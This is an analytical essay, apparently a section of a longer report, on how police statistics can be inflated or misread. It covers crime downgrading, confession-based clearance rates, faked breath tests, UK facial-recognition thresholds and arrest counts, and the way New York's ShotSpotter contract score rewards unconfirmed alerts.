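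The evidence suggests that the pressure was real, that some officials gave in to it, and that weak controls let them. Nobody has shown that Smith ordered false figures. The manipulation also doesn't explain the fall in violence. Homicides, which are very hard to conceal, have dropped every year since 2023, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. Bowser said that hospital visits for gun injuries fell by a third in the first ten months of 2025.

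### Crimes that never reach the record

When Orlando Wilson, a reforming police chief, changed how Chicago's police department kept its records, recorded larcenies rose from about 10,000 a year to about 30,000. Theft itself presumably had not tripled, so the old system must have missed most of the thefts that the new one recorded. Seidman and Couzens mention the case as a warning about comparing cities, but it also shows why a chief might prefer not to improve the records, since the reform made larceny in Chicago look three times as common.

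Police can also keep a crime off the record when they talk to the victim. Retired New York commanders told Eterno and Silverman that some precinct commanders, or aides they sent, went to crime scenes to persuade victims to change their story or not file a complaint. In England, the cuffing that Patrick described often involved officers demanding proof from victims before recording what they said. National inspectors estimated in 2014 that forces in England and Wales were failing to record about one in five crimes reported to them.

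These omissions are harder to find than downgraded offences, because an auditor needs some other trace of the crime, such as an emergency call. In August 2025 a Washington police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under a single case number, believing they were about one event. The calls were about three separate burglaries, and the records were corrected only because the dispatcher asked questions. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General treats this as an honest mistake, but a dishonest supervisor could have given the same instruction.

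The inspector general recommended that the department regularly compare emergency calls with crime reports. The department accepted all the other recommendations but declined this one, arguing that call handlers do not know the criminal code and that their first description of an event will often differ from an officer's. Both points are true, but they do not address one purpose of the comparison, which is to find calls that never led to a report.

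### Claiming to have solved more crimes

Police who manipulate crime rates try to lower them, but detectives want a high clearance rate, which is the share of recorded crimes that the police count as solved.

The sociologist Jerome Skolnick spent months with detectives in a Californian city for *Justice Without Trial* (1966) and watched how they raised their count of solved crimes. When they caught a burglar, they encouraged him to admit to earlier burglaries so that they could mark those cases as solved too. In return he could expect a lighter charge and an assurance that nobody would pursue him for the old offences. This reversed the usual scale of punishment, because a burglar with a long list of crimes had more to trade than one with a single offence. Campbell, retelling the case, added that burglars probably confessed to some crimes they had not committed.

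Suppose a town records 1,000 burglaries in a year and detectives catch 50 burglars, each for one offence. The clearance rate is 5%. If ten of those burglars each admit to 20 more of the recorded burglaries, the rate rises to 25%, although the detectives have not caught anybody else. In the formula for alert systems, an alert could produce at most one success, because success meant an arrest. If a force counted solved crimes instead, one alert that led to the arrest of such a burglar could produce 21 successes.

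Many of these confessions are true, since burglars often commit a lot of burglaries, but the number of confessions depends on how hard detectives press for them. *The Effect of the Police on Crime*, a study by James Q. Wilson and Barbara Boland, makes this point, citing Skolnick. A suspect's admissions depend on his memory, his wish to boast or to please, and how much the police want to hear. Clearance rates can therefore differ between forces for reasons unrelated to a criminal's chance of getting caught. Wilson and Boland thought that arrest ratios had problems of their own but contained less error. In the example, 50 people are arrested however many crimes they admit to.

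In English courts, a defendant can formally ask for other offences to be taken into consideration at sentencing, and the police may then count those offences as solved. This is lawful and often useful, but it became what Patrick calls nodding when officers offered improper inducements or did not much care whether the admissions were true. Stitching needed even less cooperation, because an officer could mark a case as solved without sending the evidence to anyone likely to test it.

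Watching detectives at work was a good way for Skolnick to discover the exchange, but it could not show how much the exchange added to clearance rates nationally. Checking the confessions would mean comparing each one with details that only the real burglar could know, and a detective who had just cleared 20 cases had little reason to do that.

### Breath tests that nobody took

The numbers are much firmer for roadside breath tests, because the testing devices also count them. In March 2017 the Irish police, An Garda Síochána, disclosed that their database contained far more tests than their devices had carried out. A fuller internal review that September found that officers had recorded 3,498,400 tests from 2009 to early 2017, while the devices had counted only 2,040,179. About 1.46 million tests, or 42% of the official total, had apparently never taken place.

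Officers ran the checkpoints and later typed in how many drivers they had tested, and their managers used the totals as evidence of road policing. The totals could be checked because the Medical Bureau of Road Safety, a separate public body that looks after the testing devices, had readings from their counters. Some of the gap came from poor record-keeping and guesswork, so not every missing test was a lie. But random errors would have made some totals too low, and these were overwhelmingly too high. The police commissioner, Nóirín O'Sullivan, retired a few days after the September review came out.

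Police in Victoria, Australia, announced in May 2018 that officers had faked about 258,000 breath tests over five and a half years by blowing into the devices themselves or covering the opening where a driver would blow. The fakes made up about 1.5% of 17.7 million tests. The state's insurer for road users, which helped to pay for the testing, suspended its funding. Because the devices counted the fake tests, the kind of counter check that exposed the Irish figures would have found nothing wrong, so investigators had to look for suspicious patterns in the device data.

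Fake tests almost never produce a positive result, so they raise the number of tests and lower the share that are positive. If 1% of Ireland's real tests were positive, the rate in the official figures would have been about 0.6%. The fake tests were useful only because managers were counting tests rather than drunk drivers caught.

### Manipulated records inside predictive software

Police forces also feed their records into software, including systems that predict where crime will happen or who will be involved. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford, examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive systems while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. The paper uses "dirty data" to mean records shaped by those practices, including false arrests, planted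 evidence and crime reports altered to improve the statistics.

"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" concluded that dirty data had gone directly into Chicago's predictive system. In New Orleans, it found extensive evidence of unlawful policing and a very high risk that the resulting records had reached the software, but it could not establish that they had. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the authorities disclosed so little about their systems that outsiders could not assess the risk. The paper therefore shows that the danger is realistic, but it does not measure how much dirty data distorted any prediction.

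Manipulated records can also hide the software's mistakes. Suppose a district's officers routinely record burglaries as lesser offences. Software trained on those records will predict few burglaries there, and next year's records, written by the same officers, will show few. The prediction will look accurate because the records used to train the software and the records used to test it undercount burglaries in the same way. The problem can get worse if the software also decides where officers collect the next records.

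### How far the comparison with alert systems goes

Most of the manipulation described here lowered crime figures, whereas a force that wants to defend an alert system needs to show more successes. The manipulation of clearance rates and breath tests is therefore a closer parallel than the downgrading of thefts in Washington or New York, though each method has a plausible counterpart in an alert system's records.

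| What police did | Police example | Possible equivalent with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassified an event | Valued stolen goods at $49 | Record an unconfirmed alert as a true match |
| Left an event out | Talked a victim out of complaining | Leave a false alert out of the log |
| Claimed extra solved cases | Traded leniency for confessions | Credit the system with every offence an arrested person admits |
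| Invented activity | Blew into a breath-test device | Set off alerts with staff who are on the watchlist for testing, and count them |

The right-hand column lists possibilities, and some would be harder to carry out than the police versions. Software can log every alert automatically, so an officer cannot just type in a larger number. But Washington's records system also logged every edit, which did little while nobody read the logs.

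Unlike the Washington captain, a manager can inflate an arrest total without dishonesty. The captain had to put a wrong heading on 360 separate reports, and an auditor could compare each heading with the account underneath it. A manager who loosens a threshold changes one setting, perhaps for a good reason, and every arrest that follows is real. An auditor who checked all 189 arrests at the loose setting in the earlier example might find each one correctly recorded, even though the total was inflated. Neither rules against falsifying records nor the independent review unit that Washington is now rebuilding would have prevented this.

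The closest police parallel is probably a case of what Patrick called skewing. In the 2000s the British government set a target of 1.25 million offences brought to justice a year in England and Wales by 2007–08. Convictions, cautions and on-the-spot penalties all counted towards it, and a caution for a playground fight counted as much as a conviction for rape. This gave officers a reason to deal formally with minor misbehaviour that they might once have settled with a talking-to. The number of children receiving a first caution or conviction peaked in 2006–07 and fell steeply after the government dropped the target. Other policies changed as well, so the target may not explain all of the rise and fall.

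Most of those children had presumably done what the police said they had, and officers recorded it correctly. But officers had in effect lowered the threshold for how serious an incident had to be before they took formal action. The rise in the total was therefore not evidence that the police had become any better at catching serious offenders.

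## What do arrest counts show about facial recognition?

In September 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold on a national face-matching system. They lowered it the next month because forces complained about getting too few leads. The figures from this episode are much easier to inflate than the arrest totals from London's street cameras, where the threshold has stayed strict.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

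The national system searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and the software returns the custody photographs that look most like it and score above the threshold. The police call this retrospective facial recognition because the search happens after the event. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of official tests on the software. Here, an alert is a search that returns at least one possible match.

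The tests had found that the software wrongly matched women, Black people and people aged 40 or under more often than others. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstruct the police response from documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher match threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces objected to the loss of "investigative leads", and the council restored the old threshold. At the current volume of searches, about 10,500 more searches a month return a possible match at the old threshold than would at the higher one.

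The police lead for the database said that the council had not taken the decision lightly. The council aimed to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm", according to a statement quoted by the online magazine DESIblitz. That defence is reasonable if enough of the extra matches were correct. But investigative leads are just alerts, and neither the forces nor the council have published how many of the extra leads pointed to the right person.

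Few people outside the police and the Home Office could have asked about the bias. Ministers first heard of it in October 2024, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, heard more than a year later. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

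### How many of the lost matches were wrong?

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test results. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a collection of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not. The software should have returned the person searched for in the first group and nobody in the second.

| Threshold | Wrong person returned, when not on file | Right person returned, when on file |
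|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds fewer than one extra person in every hundred who are on file, but it also produces a wrong match in 30 more of every hundred searches for people who are not on file. Almost all the extra matches are therefore wrong, at least with the laboratory's photographs.

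The bias depends on the threshold too. At 0.80, the software returned a wrong match in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not on file, compared with 0.1% for white women. At 0.85, wrong matches were so rare that the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. At 0.90, there were no wrong matches, but the software missed more people who were on file. It found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

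The Home Office and the police chiefs refuse to say which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people on file. Going by the laboratory's results, that means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

These percentages do not apply directly to police searches. The laboratory mostly used clear photographs, while a still from a security camera may be dark or blurred, which lowers the score of a correct match. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, so it contains many more lookalikes. On the other hand, the laboratory tested similar numbers of people from each ethnic group. It calculated that the rate of wrong matches at 0.70 would fall from 34% to 13% if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested by the police.

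The fall from 56% to 14% could therefore reflect very different mixes of correct and wrong matches. Suppose first that the software performs as well on police images as it did on the laboratory's. It would then find about 92% of people on file at the stricter setting and nearly all of them at the looser one. If every match at the stricter setting is correct, about 15% of searches are for somebody on file. The looser setting would then add only about one percentage point of correct matches, and the other 41 points of the increase would be wrong matches.

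Now suppose that poor images reduce the share of people found to 40% at the stricter setting and 90% at the looser one. Then 35% of searches are for somebody on file, and the looser setting adds correct matches in 17.5% of searches and wrong ones in 24.5%. The forces would have had good reason to complain, because the stricter setting would have missed more than half of the suspects that the looser one would have found.

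If the images were even worse, most of the extra matches could be correct. So nobody can say whether the fourfold difference is all false matches, all useful leads, or a mix. The forces could find out by following up a sample of the extra matches.

A wrong match takes an officer's time and may make an innocent person a suspect. A trained operator and an investigating officer are both supposed to review each possible match before anyone acts on it. According to Wilding and Boffey, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match.

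The software is also old. Its maker, Cognitec, released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has chosen software from another company, Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. In the laboratory's tests, the Idemia software found everyone on file and matched nobody wrongly over a wide range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* (2025). Within that range, loosening the threshold would add no matches. Blurred images will presumably be harder to match.

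The Home Office planned to test the new software in live police work in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. There appears to be no public account yet of how the test went. Before the end of March 2026, police inspectors were also due to begin examining whether the bias had affected anyone.

### Ten false alerts in three million faces

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police used it to scan 3,147,436 faces in London. The system issued 2,077 alerts, and officers made 962 arrests. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, counts 2,067 of the alerts as true, which leaves ten false ones.

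The force gives its false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is ten false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 0.48%, about 1,500 times as much, which is the figure that matters to an officer deciding whether to approach someone. That is still low, and probably few other grounds for a police stop are wrong about identity only once in 200 times.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, BBC News reported. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times. If the share were much smaller, chance would be a poor explanation.

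### What happens after an alert

The Metropolitan Police log for 2026 lists the place, duration, watchlist size, minimum threshold, estimated number of faces seen and alert outcomes for each deployment up to 16 October. The threshold is 0.64 every time. (POST gives 0.6 for the earlier year, which may be rounding.) The log does not give the score for each alert, the reason each person was on the watchlist or the offence for each arrest.

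Its rows add up to 2,878 alerts from about 4.65 million faces. Of these alerts, 1,496 (52%) led to an arrest, 312 led to some other outcome, and 1,051 led to no action. Staff recorded only 17 false alerts in total, so in at least 1,034 of the cases with no action, the software had apparently found the right person.

This does not necessarily mean that the police wasted their time. Some people are on the list only so that officers can check them, and a check that finds nothing wrong would presumably be recorded as no action. Some people may also have disappeared into the crowd. Big Brother Watch told BBC News that most of the people flagged in 2024–25 were not wanted for arrest. The totals show only that officers did not arrest most of them, and some may have been wanted and got away. A column giving the reason each person was on the list would show whether most were wanted for arrest.

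"Other" outcomes are just as unclear. At Uxbridge on 27 April, the cameras issued 14 alerts, which led to two arrests, 11 other outcomes and one case of no action. When police returned on 5 June, 12 alerts led to three arrests, one other outcome and eight cases of no action. Counting both arrests and other outcomes as successes gives a hit rate of 93% on the first visit and 33% on the second. The cameras may have picked up different kinds of people on the two days, or staff may have disagreed about what counts as an outcome.

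Staff marked 49 alerts as "true unconfirmed", meaning they judged the match correct without an identity check, and none as "false unconfirmed". The force leaves these 49 out of its false alert rate. Fewer than 1% of the other alerts were wrong, so if the unconfirmed ones were equally reliable, the most likely number of mistakes among them would be zero. If all 49 were wrong, false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3% of all alerts. Leaving them out matters little here because there are so few, but it would matter a great deal for a system that left most of its alerts unchecked.

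The log also contains errors. The entry for King's Cross on 16 May lists three alerts and three arrests, but zeros in all four columns for true and false alerts. The entry for Uxbridge on 1 October gives a false alert rate of 0.00008%, a hundred times too low, probably because somebody forgot to convert a fraction into a percentage. These errors don't change the totals much, but they suggest that people fill in the log by hand and that nobody checks the arithmetic before publication.

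### Are London's arrests inflated?

In the formula for background yield, the arrests that follow mistaken alerts equal b × F, where F is the number of alerts on people who are not targets and b is the share of those alerts that end in an arrest. In London, F was ten in 2024–25 and 17 in the 2026 log. Even if all of these alerts had led to arrests, they would account for about 1% of the total in either period. At 3.6%, the arrest rate for searches without suspicion, they would have led to less than one arrest in each period. The force reports that nobody has ever been arrested because of a mistaken alert.

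The calculation relies on the police's own count of false alerts, but an arrest based on mistaken identity is difficult to sustain for long, because officers check who the person is and a warrant names a specific person.

About nine in ten of the people arrested were already wanted before the cameras identified them. Biometric Update breaks the 2024–25 arrests down into 549 people wanted by the courts, 347 wanted by the Metropolitan Police and 85 others, apparently for breaching court-imposed conditions. These add up to 981 instead of 962, so some people may be in two groups. The force's case holds up well on both points, and there is no sign that a loose threshold has inflated its arrest count.

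Arrests for breaches of conditions are the weakest part of the total, because some breaches come to light only when an officer checks. They made up 37 of the 173 arrests (21%) in the Croydon trial of fixed cameras, compared with about 9% across London in 2024–25. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes three such arrests. Police already suspected two of the men, so those arrests did not depend on a check. One was wanted for failing to report to a police station, and the other on suspicion of breaching his conditions as a registered sex offender. Officers found the third man in breach of his electronic tag conditions, but the announcement does not make clear whether they knew of the breach before they stopped him.

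Even so, monthly arrests have risen quickly, from about 80 in 2024–25 to about 157 in 2026. The cameras led to 61 arrests at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, and the log lists 129 for the same two days of the 2026 event. After a court ruled that the Metropolitan Police was using the cameras lawfully, the force published *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, in which the commissioner, Mark Rowley, cited a total of more than 2,100 arrests as evidence that the technology works.

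Nearly all of the increase in monthly arrests came from scanning more people. The force scanned about 260,000 faces a month in the first period and 490,000 in the second. Arrests per 10,000 faces hardly changed, at 3.1 and 3.2. Alerts per 10,000 faces fell slightly, from 6.6 to 6.2, whereas a looser threshold should have raised them. The additional arrests may be worth having, but they are evidence of more deployments rather than better software.

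The log doesn't record people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. Counting them requires a test in which volunteers on the watchlist walk past the cameras.

The arrest count also doesn't show which arrests would have happened without the cameras. One woman arrested in Croydon had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so she probably would not have been arrested without them. But a man arrested during the same camera trial was wanted for an alleged rape in Croydon that November, so detectives would already have been looking for him.

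### The same cameras in different places

Forces using similar systems get different results, so arrests do not measure the quality of the software. Several of the figures come from press reports. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives the total for Westminster, the borough that includes the West End, and its *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* covers Immigration Enforcement's small trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Statewatch's *England* (2026) repeats a count for Essex from The Guardian. The Essex count deserves some caution because the same article gives London only 44 arrests for the first four months of 2026, while the police log lists 505. Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, is the source for the trial at London's railway stations.

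| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3.15 million | 962 | 3.1 |
| London, January to mid-October 2026 | 4.65 million | 1,496 | 3.2 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 3.7 |
| Westminster, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | under 1.5 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 0.5 |
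| Holyhead, November 2025 | 7,500 | 1 | 1.3 |
| London railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Croydon and Westminster are part of London, so their rows overlap with the first two. The Holyhead result is based on a single arrest, and the count could easily have been zero or three.

Location explains some of the variation. The Metropolitan Police log for 2026 lists four deployments at Oxford Circus, in London's main shopping district, with about 152,000 faces and 14 arrests. It lists three on Brixton Road in south London, with about 109,000 faces and 43 arrests. Brixton Road had more than four times as many arrests per face, at the same threshold and with watchlists of similar length. Many people at Oxford Circus are tourists or shoppers from outside London, and a list of people wanted in London will include few of them.

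The watchlists at these sites were probably also much the same. Lists for different parts of London on the same day usually differ in length by only a few dozen names out of about 17,000. On 6 January, for instance, Ilford's list had 16,843 images and Harrow's had 16,834. The force describes each Croydon list as bespoke, but lists drawn up separately for each neighbourhood would probably not be so close in length.

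The British Transport Police, who police the railways, began their rail trial of facial recognition at London Bridge station in February 2026. Over six months, the cameras issued one alert, which was false. Liang reports no arrests "directly" from facial recognition, so officers at the stations may have arrested people for other reasons. The trial cost £320,786.

The rail trial's low number of alerts cannot be entirely due to commuters being less likely to be wanted than people on a high street. The Metropolitan Police also put cameras beside major stations. On Duke Street Hill, next to London Bridge, they had eight alerts from about 28,000 faces on 1 July. Single deployments at King's Cross and Waterloo stations, in April and May, added 12 alerts from about 46,000 faces. The three deployments led to 11 arrests. At their combined alert rate, the rail trial would have produced about 135 alerts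 from a similar crowd.

The supplier was also the same. Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial* (2026) identifies the software as NeoFace, from the Japanese company NEC, which also supplies British police forces with their live facial recognition software. The threshold or the camera positions may have differed, but the watchlist is the most likely cause. The trial was meant to find people wanted for serious crimes, and a short list of such people would produce very few alerts even if the software worked perfectly.

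Fraser Sampson, a specialist in biometrics and surveillance cameras, explained the result by saying that several conditions all have to be right at once, including the place, the time of day, who is on the list and whether those people are likely to pass. The Russian newspaper Российская газета reported his comments in *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's reporting. The transport police had tried to meet the last condition. Before the trial, they said they would choose stations where their data suggested that serious offenders would pass (Jacques, 2025, *BTP to trial use of live facial recognition at stations*).

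If the list was the cause, we can learn as little about the software from the zero as from Croydon's 173 arrests. The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with the same six months a year earlier, and that offences in the category of violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Recorded crime is in one way a better measure than arrests, because issuing more alerts does not by itself reduce it. But the announcement compares Croydon only with its own past. If crime fell by a similar amount in parts of London without fixed cameras, the cameras may have contributed little to the fall in Croydon.

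The choice of Croydon further weakens the comparison. The force picked it because it was a crime hotspot where earlier deployments had gone well. When a place is chosen because its crime is unusually high, crime there often falls afterwards whatever the police do. Vans with facial recognition cameras had also been visiting Croydon before the trial, so the earlier period may not have been free of the technology. Statewatch requested the full evaluation under freedom of information law, and the force replied that it would include information on the trial in an annual report due around October 2026.

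The British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* (2026) announces more deployments, this time on the Underground. The force would probably learn more from using the Metropolitan Police's watchlist at London Bridge for a few days, which would show whether its own watchlist was the reason for the single alert.

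## What happens when an alert counts as correct until someone disproves it?

London's police left few of their facial recognition alerts unconfirmed, but most gunshot detector alerts remain unconfirmed. Officers arrive after the noise is over and usually find nothing to show whether it came from a gun. Whoever scores the system must decide how to count these alerts. In New York, that decision alone can change one month's result from 13% to 95%.

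New York uses ShotSpotter, the best-known of these detectors. Its maker, the Californian company SoundThinking, was itself called ShotSpotter until 2023.

### From a loud noise to a police car

More than 2,000 sensors around New York pick up sudden loud sounds. When several register the same sound, software locates it from its direction and arrival time at each sensor. An algorithm flags the sounds that resemble gunfire. A company employee listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and either sends an alert to the police or dismisses the sound.

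The company aims to finish this within a minute. In June 2023 it took 43 seconds on average, according to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. The first officers arrived 3 minutes and 50 seconds after the alert.

Fireworks and backfiring cars can sound much like guns, and reviewers dismiss most of what the sensors pick up. The system therefore has two thresholds, one in the algorithm and one in the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who accepts more doubtful sounds as gunfire lowers the second threshold, but outsiders have no number they could check to see the change.

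### New York's contract score

When the New York Police Department (NYPD) renewed its contract in 2021, it added a performance target. The system had to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire within the covered areas, leaving out silenced weapons and the smallest calibres, and locate each shot to within 25 metres. The department and the company measure this with a formula:

score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives).

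Published alerts are those the company sends to the police. A missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the sensors did not detect, and a false negative is a shooting that the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. In both cases the police receive no alert and have to tell the company about the shooting.

The formula resembles a detection rate, except that its numerator counts every alert instead of only real shootings, so an alert for a firework counts as much as an alert for a murder. Each added alert increases both the numerator and the denominator by one, which always brings the fraction closer to 1. Unlike an arrest count, this score rises even if none of the added alerts leads to anything.

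In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan. The police knew of 25 missed incidents and five false negatives, so the score was 105/135, or 78%. Suppose the company had sent x further alerts, all of them false. To reach the target,

(105 + x) / (135 + x) = 0.9,

which gives x = 165. The score would then have been 270/300, exactly 90%, and the system would have missed the same 30 shootings. With 1,000 false alerts the score would have been 97%, and it tends to 100% as the number grows.

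An extra 165 alerts is about six a day. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert in June 2023. At that rate, the false alerts would have taken 88 hours of police time but cost the company very little.

The published figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. Manhattan had 18 misses in both July and December 2022, but its score rose from 84% to 89% because the number of alerts rose from 95 to 143. The formula gives the higher score whether the additional alerts were for real shootings or fireworks, although only real shootings would justify the increase.

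The two lines of the formula also use different standards of evidence. A miss counts only if somebody has confirmed the shooting, but an alert counts without any confirmation. Suppose 20% of the February alerts were confirmed, the highest share the auditors found citywide in any month they checked. Requiring confirmation for both would then give 21 alerts and 30 misses, a score of 41%.

If the system falls short in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes the city two weeks' fees for that borough. The NYPD claimed this credit for two quarters of 2022, both times because the system fell short in Manhattan. The company faces no penalty for false alerts. The New York City Comptroller's press release *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) concludes that the contract gives the company a strong incentive to over-report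 loud noises.

It is much less clear whether the company acted on the incentive, and the audit does not show that anyone loosened the threshold for alerts. From January to June 2023 the score was above 90% in all five boroughs, but only 8% to 13% of alerts were confirmed, compared with 20% and 17% in the two months of 2022 that the auditors checked. A looser threshold would produce this pattern. However, the company said it had also moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, which could have raised the score legitimately. The confirmed shares also cover the whole city, although only Manhattan had been failing, and the months compared fall in different seasons.

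### One month, three verdicts

In June 2023 the NYPD responded to 940 alerts. It classed 122 as confirmed and 47 as unfounded, for instance because the noise was firecrackers. The other 771 were unconfirmed.

| Treatment of unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 122 of 940 | 13% |
| Leave them out | 122 of 169 | 72% |
| Count them as correct | 893 of 940 | 95% |

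Brad Lander, the comptroller at the time, preferred the first row. CBS News' *ShotSpotter technology sends NYPD after false alarms 87% of the time* quotes him comparing the system to a student who gets 87% of the answers wrong. The audit does not support that comparison, because officers had shown 5% of the alerts to be wrong and did not know whether another 82% were. The New York contract makes the opposite mistake. It counts even the 47 unfounded alerts in the company's favour, which in a way goes further than the last row.

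If the police classified the confirmed and unfounded alerts correctly, between 13% and 95% of all alerts were for real shootings. The exact share depends on how often officers find evidence of a real shooting. If they find it half the time, the 122 confirmed alerts imply 244 real shootings, or 26% of all alerts. The share reaches 95% only if every unconfirmed alert was real, which would mean there was evidence for only about one shooting in seven, even counting emergency calls as evidence. That rate seems low, but nobody appears to have measured it in New York.

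June 2023 was a fairly ordinary month. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents people accused of crimes and wants the city to drop ShotSpotter, obtained the NYPD's tracking data for March 2015 to August 2024. The police had confirmed 16.6% of the 75,266 alerts in the data.

In the same data, the number of alerts rises by 200% to 250% around Independence Day and by 175% to 375% around New Year's Eve, while the confirmed share falls. Fireworks are a more obvious explanation than celebratory gunfire, so many of the unconfirmed alerts on those days are probably false. This is weaker evidence about unconfirmed alerts on ordinary days, when there are fewer fireworks for the system to mistake for gunshots.

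### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking often says that ShotSpotter is more than 97% accurate. The figure comes from Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which SoundThinking commissioned. Edgeworth examined about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021, across all the company's clients, and calculated an accuracy of 97.69%. Clients had reported only 0.36% of the alerts as not being gunfire.

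This calculation counts only the errors that clients reported. For a false alert to count as an error, officers have to find out that it was false, which is difficult when there is nothing at the scene. Their department then has to report it to the company, and the company has to agree. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the alert counts as correct.

Edgeworth tested for part of this problem. It removed the clients that reported possible errors at the lowest rate per alert, and the accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This shows that a few clients that rarely reported errors were not responsible for the result. It cannot show whether clients in general report most of their errors, because a client that reports one error in ten would look normal if the others did the same.

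New York's figures suggest that many errors go unreported. The 47 unfounded alerts of June 2023 were 5% of that month's total, about 14 times the false alert rate that Edgeworth calculated. The periods are different and the sensors may be less accurate in New York, but a gap that large is difficult to explain if departments report most of the errors they find.

SoundThinking also argues, in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, that police who kept responding to alerts and finding nothing would soon lose confidence in the system and stop relying on it. In the same article, it says that real gunfire often leaves nothing for officers to find. This weakens the first argument, because officers then can't learn from finding nothing that the alerts are false.

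### Shootings that nobody reports

New York's formula can also undercount misses, because officers go to the site of every alert but nobody searches places without an alert. The police learn of a miss only if someone calls 911 or a patrol comes across the shooting. Whether anybody checks a case therefore depends on the result of the test being evaluated, a problem statisticians call *verification bias*.

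Suppose there are 100 shootings in a month, and the system issues alerts for 50 of them and no false alerts. Its detection rate is 50%. If residents call 911 about one shooting in ten, the police hear of only five of the 50 misses. The contract score is then 50/55, or 91%, so the system passes.

The system looks better when fewer people call, and installing the sensors could itself discourage calls if residents assume that the police already know. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) cites a study of St. Louis in which 911 calls about gunfire fell by roughly 30% after ShotSpotter arrived. In the example, a 30% fall would reduce the known misses from 5 to 3.5 on average and raise the score to 93%, with no change in what the system detects.

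### When the alert is part of the evidence

Alerts are subject to *incorporation bias*, which occurs when a test's result is part of the evidence used to decide whether the test was right. SoundThinking's article on Chicago is a clear example, since it asserts that an alert "is, itself, digital evidence that gunfire occurred".

An independent expert might learn a good deal from the recording, but a company reviewer has already listened to it and decided it was gunfire, which is why there was an alert. Suppose 40 of 100 alerts are real shootings, the other 60 are fireworks, and officers find shell casings for 20 of the shootings. If the recordings count as proof, all 100 alerts count as correct. The same would be true if only ten were real shootings, so the result doesn't measure the system's accuracy.

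A milder form of the problem can affect the confirmed alerts too. An officer who believes that someone has just fired a gun will search the pavement carefully, and in a neighbourhood with many shootings may find a casing from last week. If a careful search of a random corner turned up an old casing 3% of the time, 940 alerts would produce about 28 confirmations even if nobody had fired a shot. The 3% is invented, but an evaluator would need to know the real rate before accepting all 122 confirmations.

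Emergency calls are better evidence, because callers don't normally know about the alert. People had separately called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings. But callers, like the software, can mistake a firework for a gunshot, so a call mainly confirms that there was a loud bang.

The other 33 confirmed shootings had no 911 call. These are the cases where the system most plausibly alerted the police to a shooting they would not otherwise have heard about. They made up 3.5% of all alerts.

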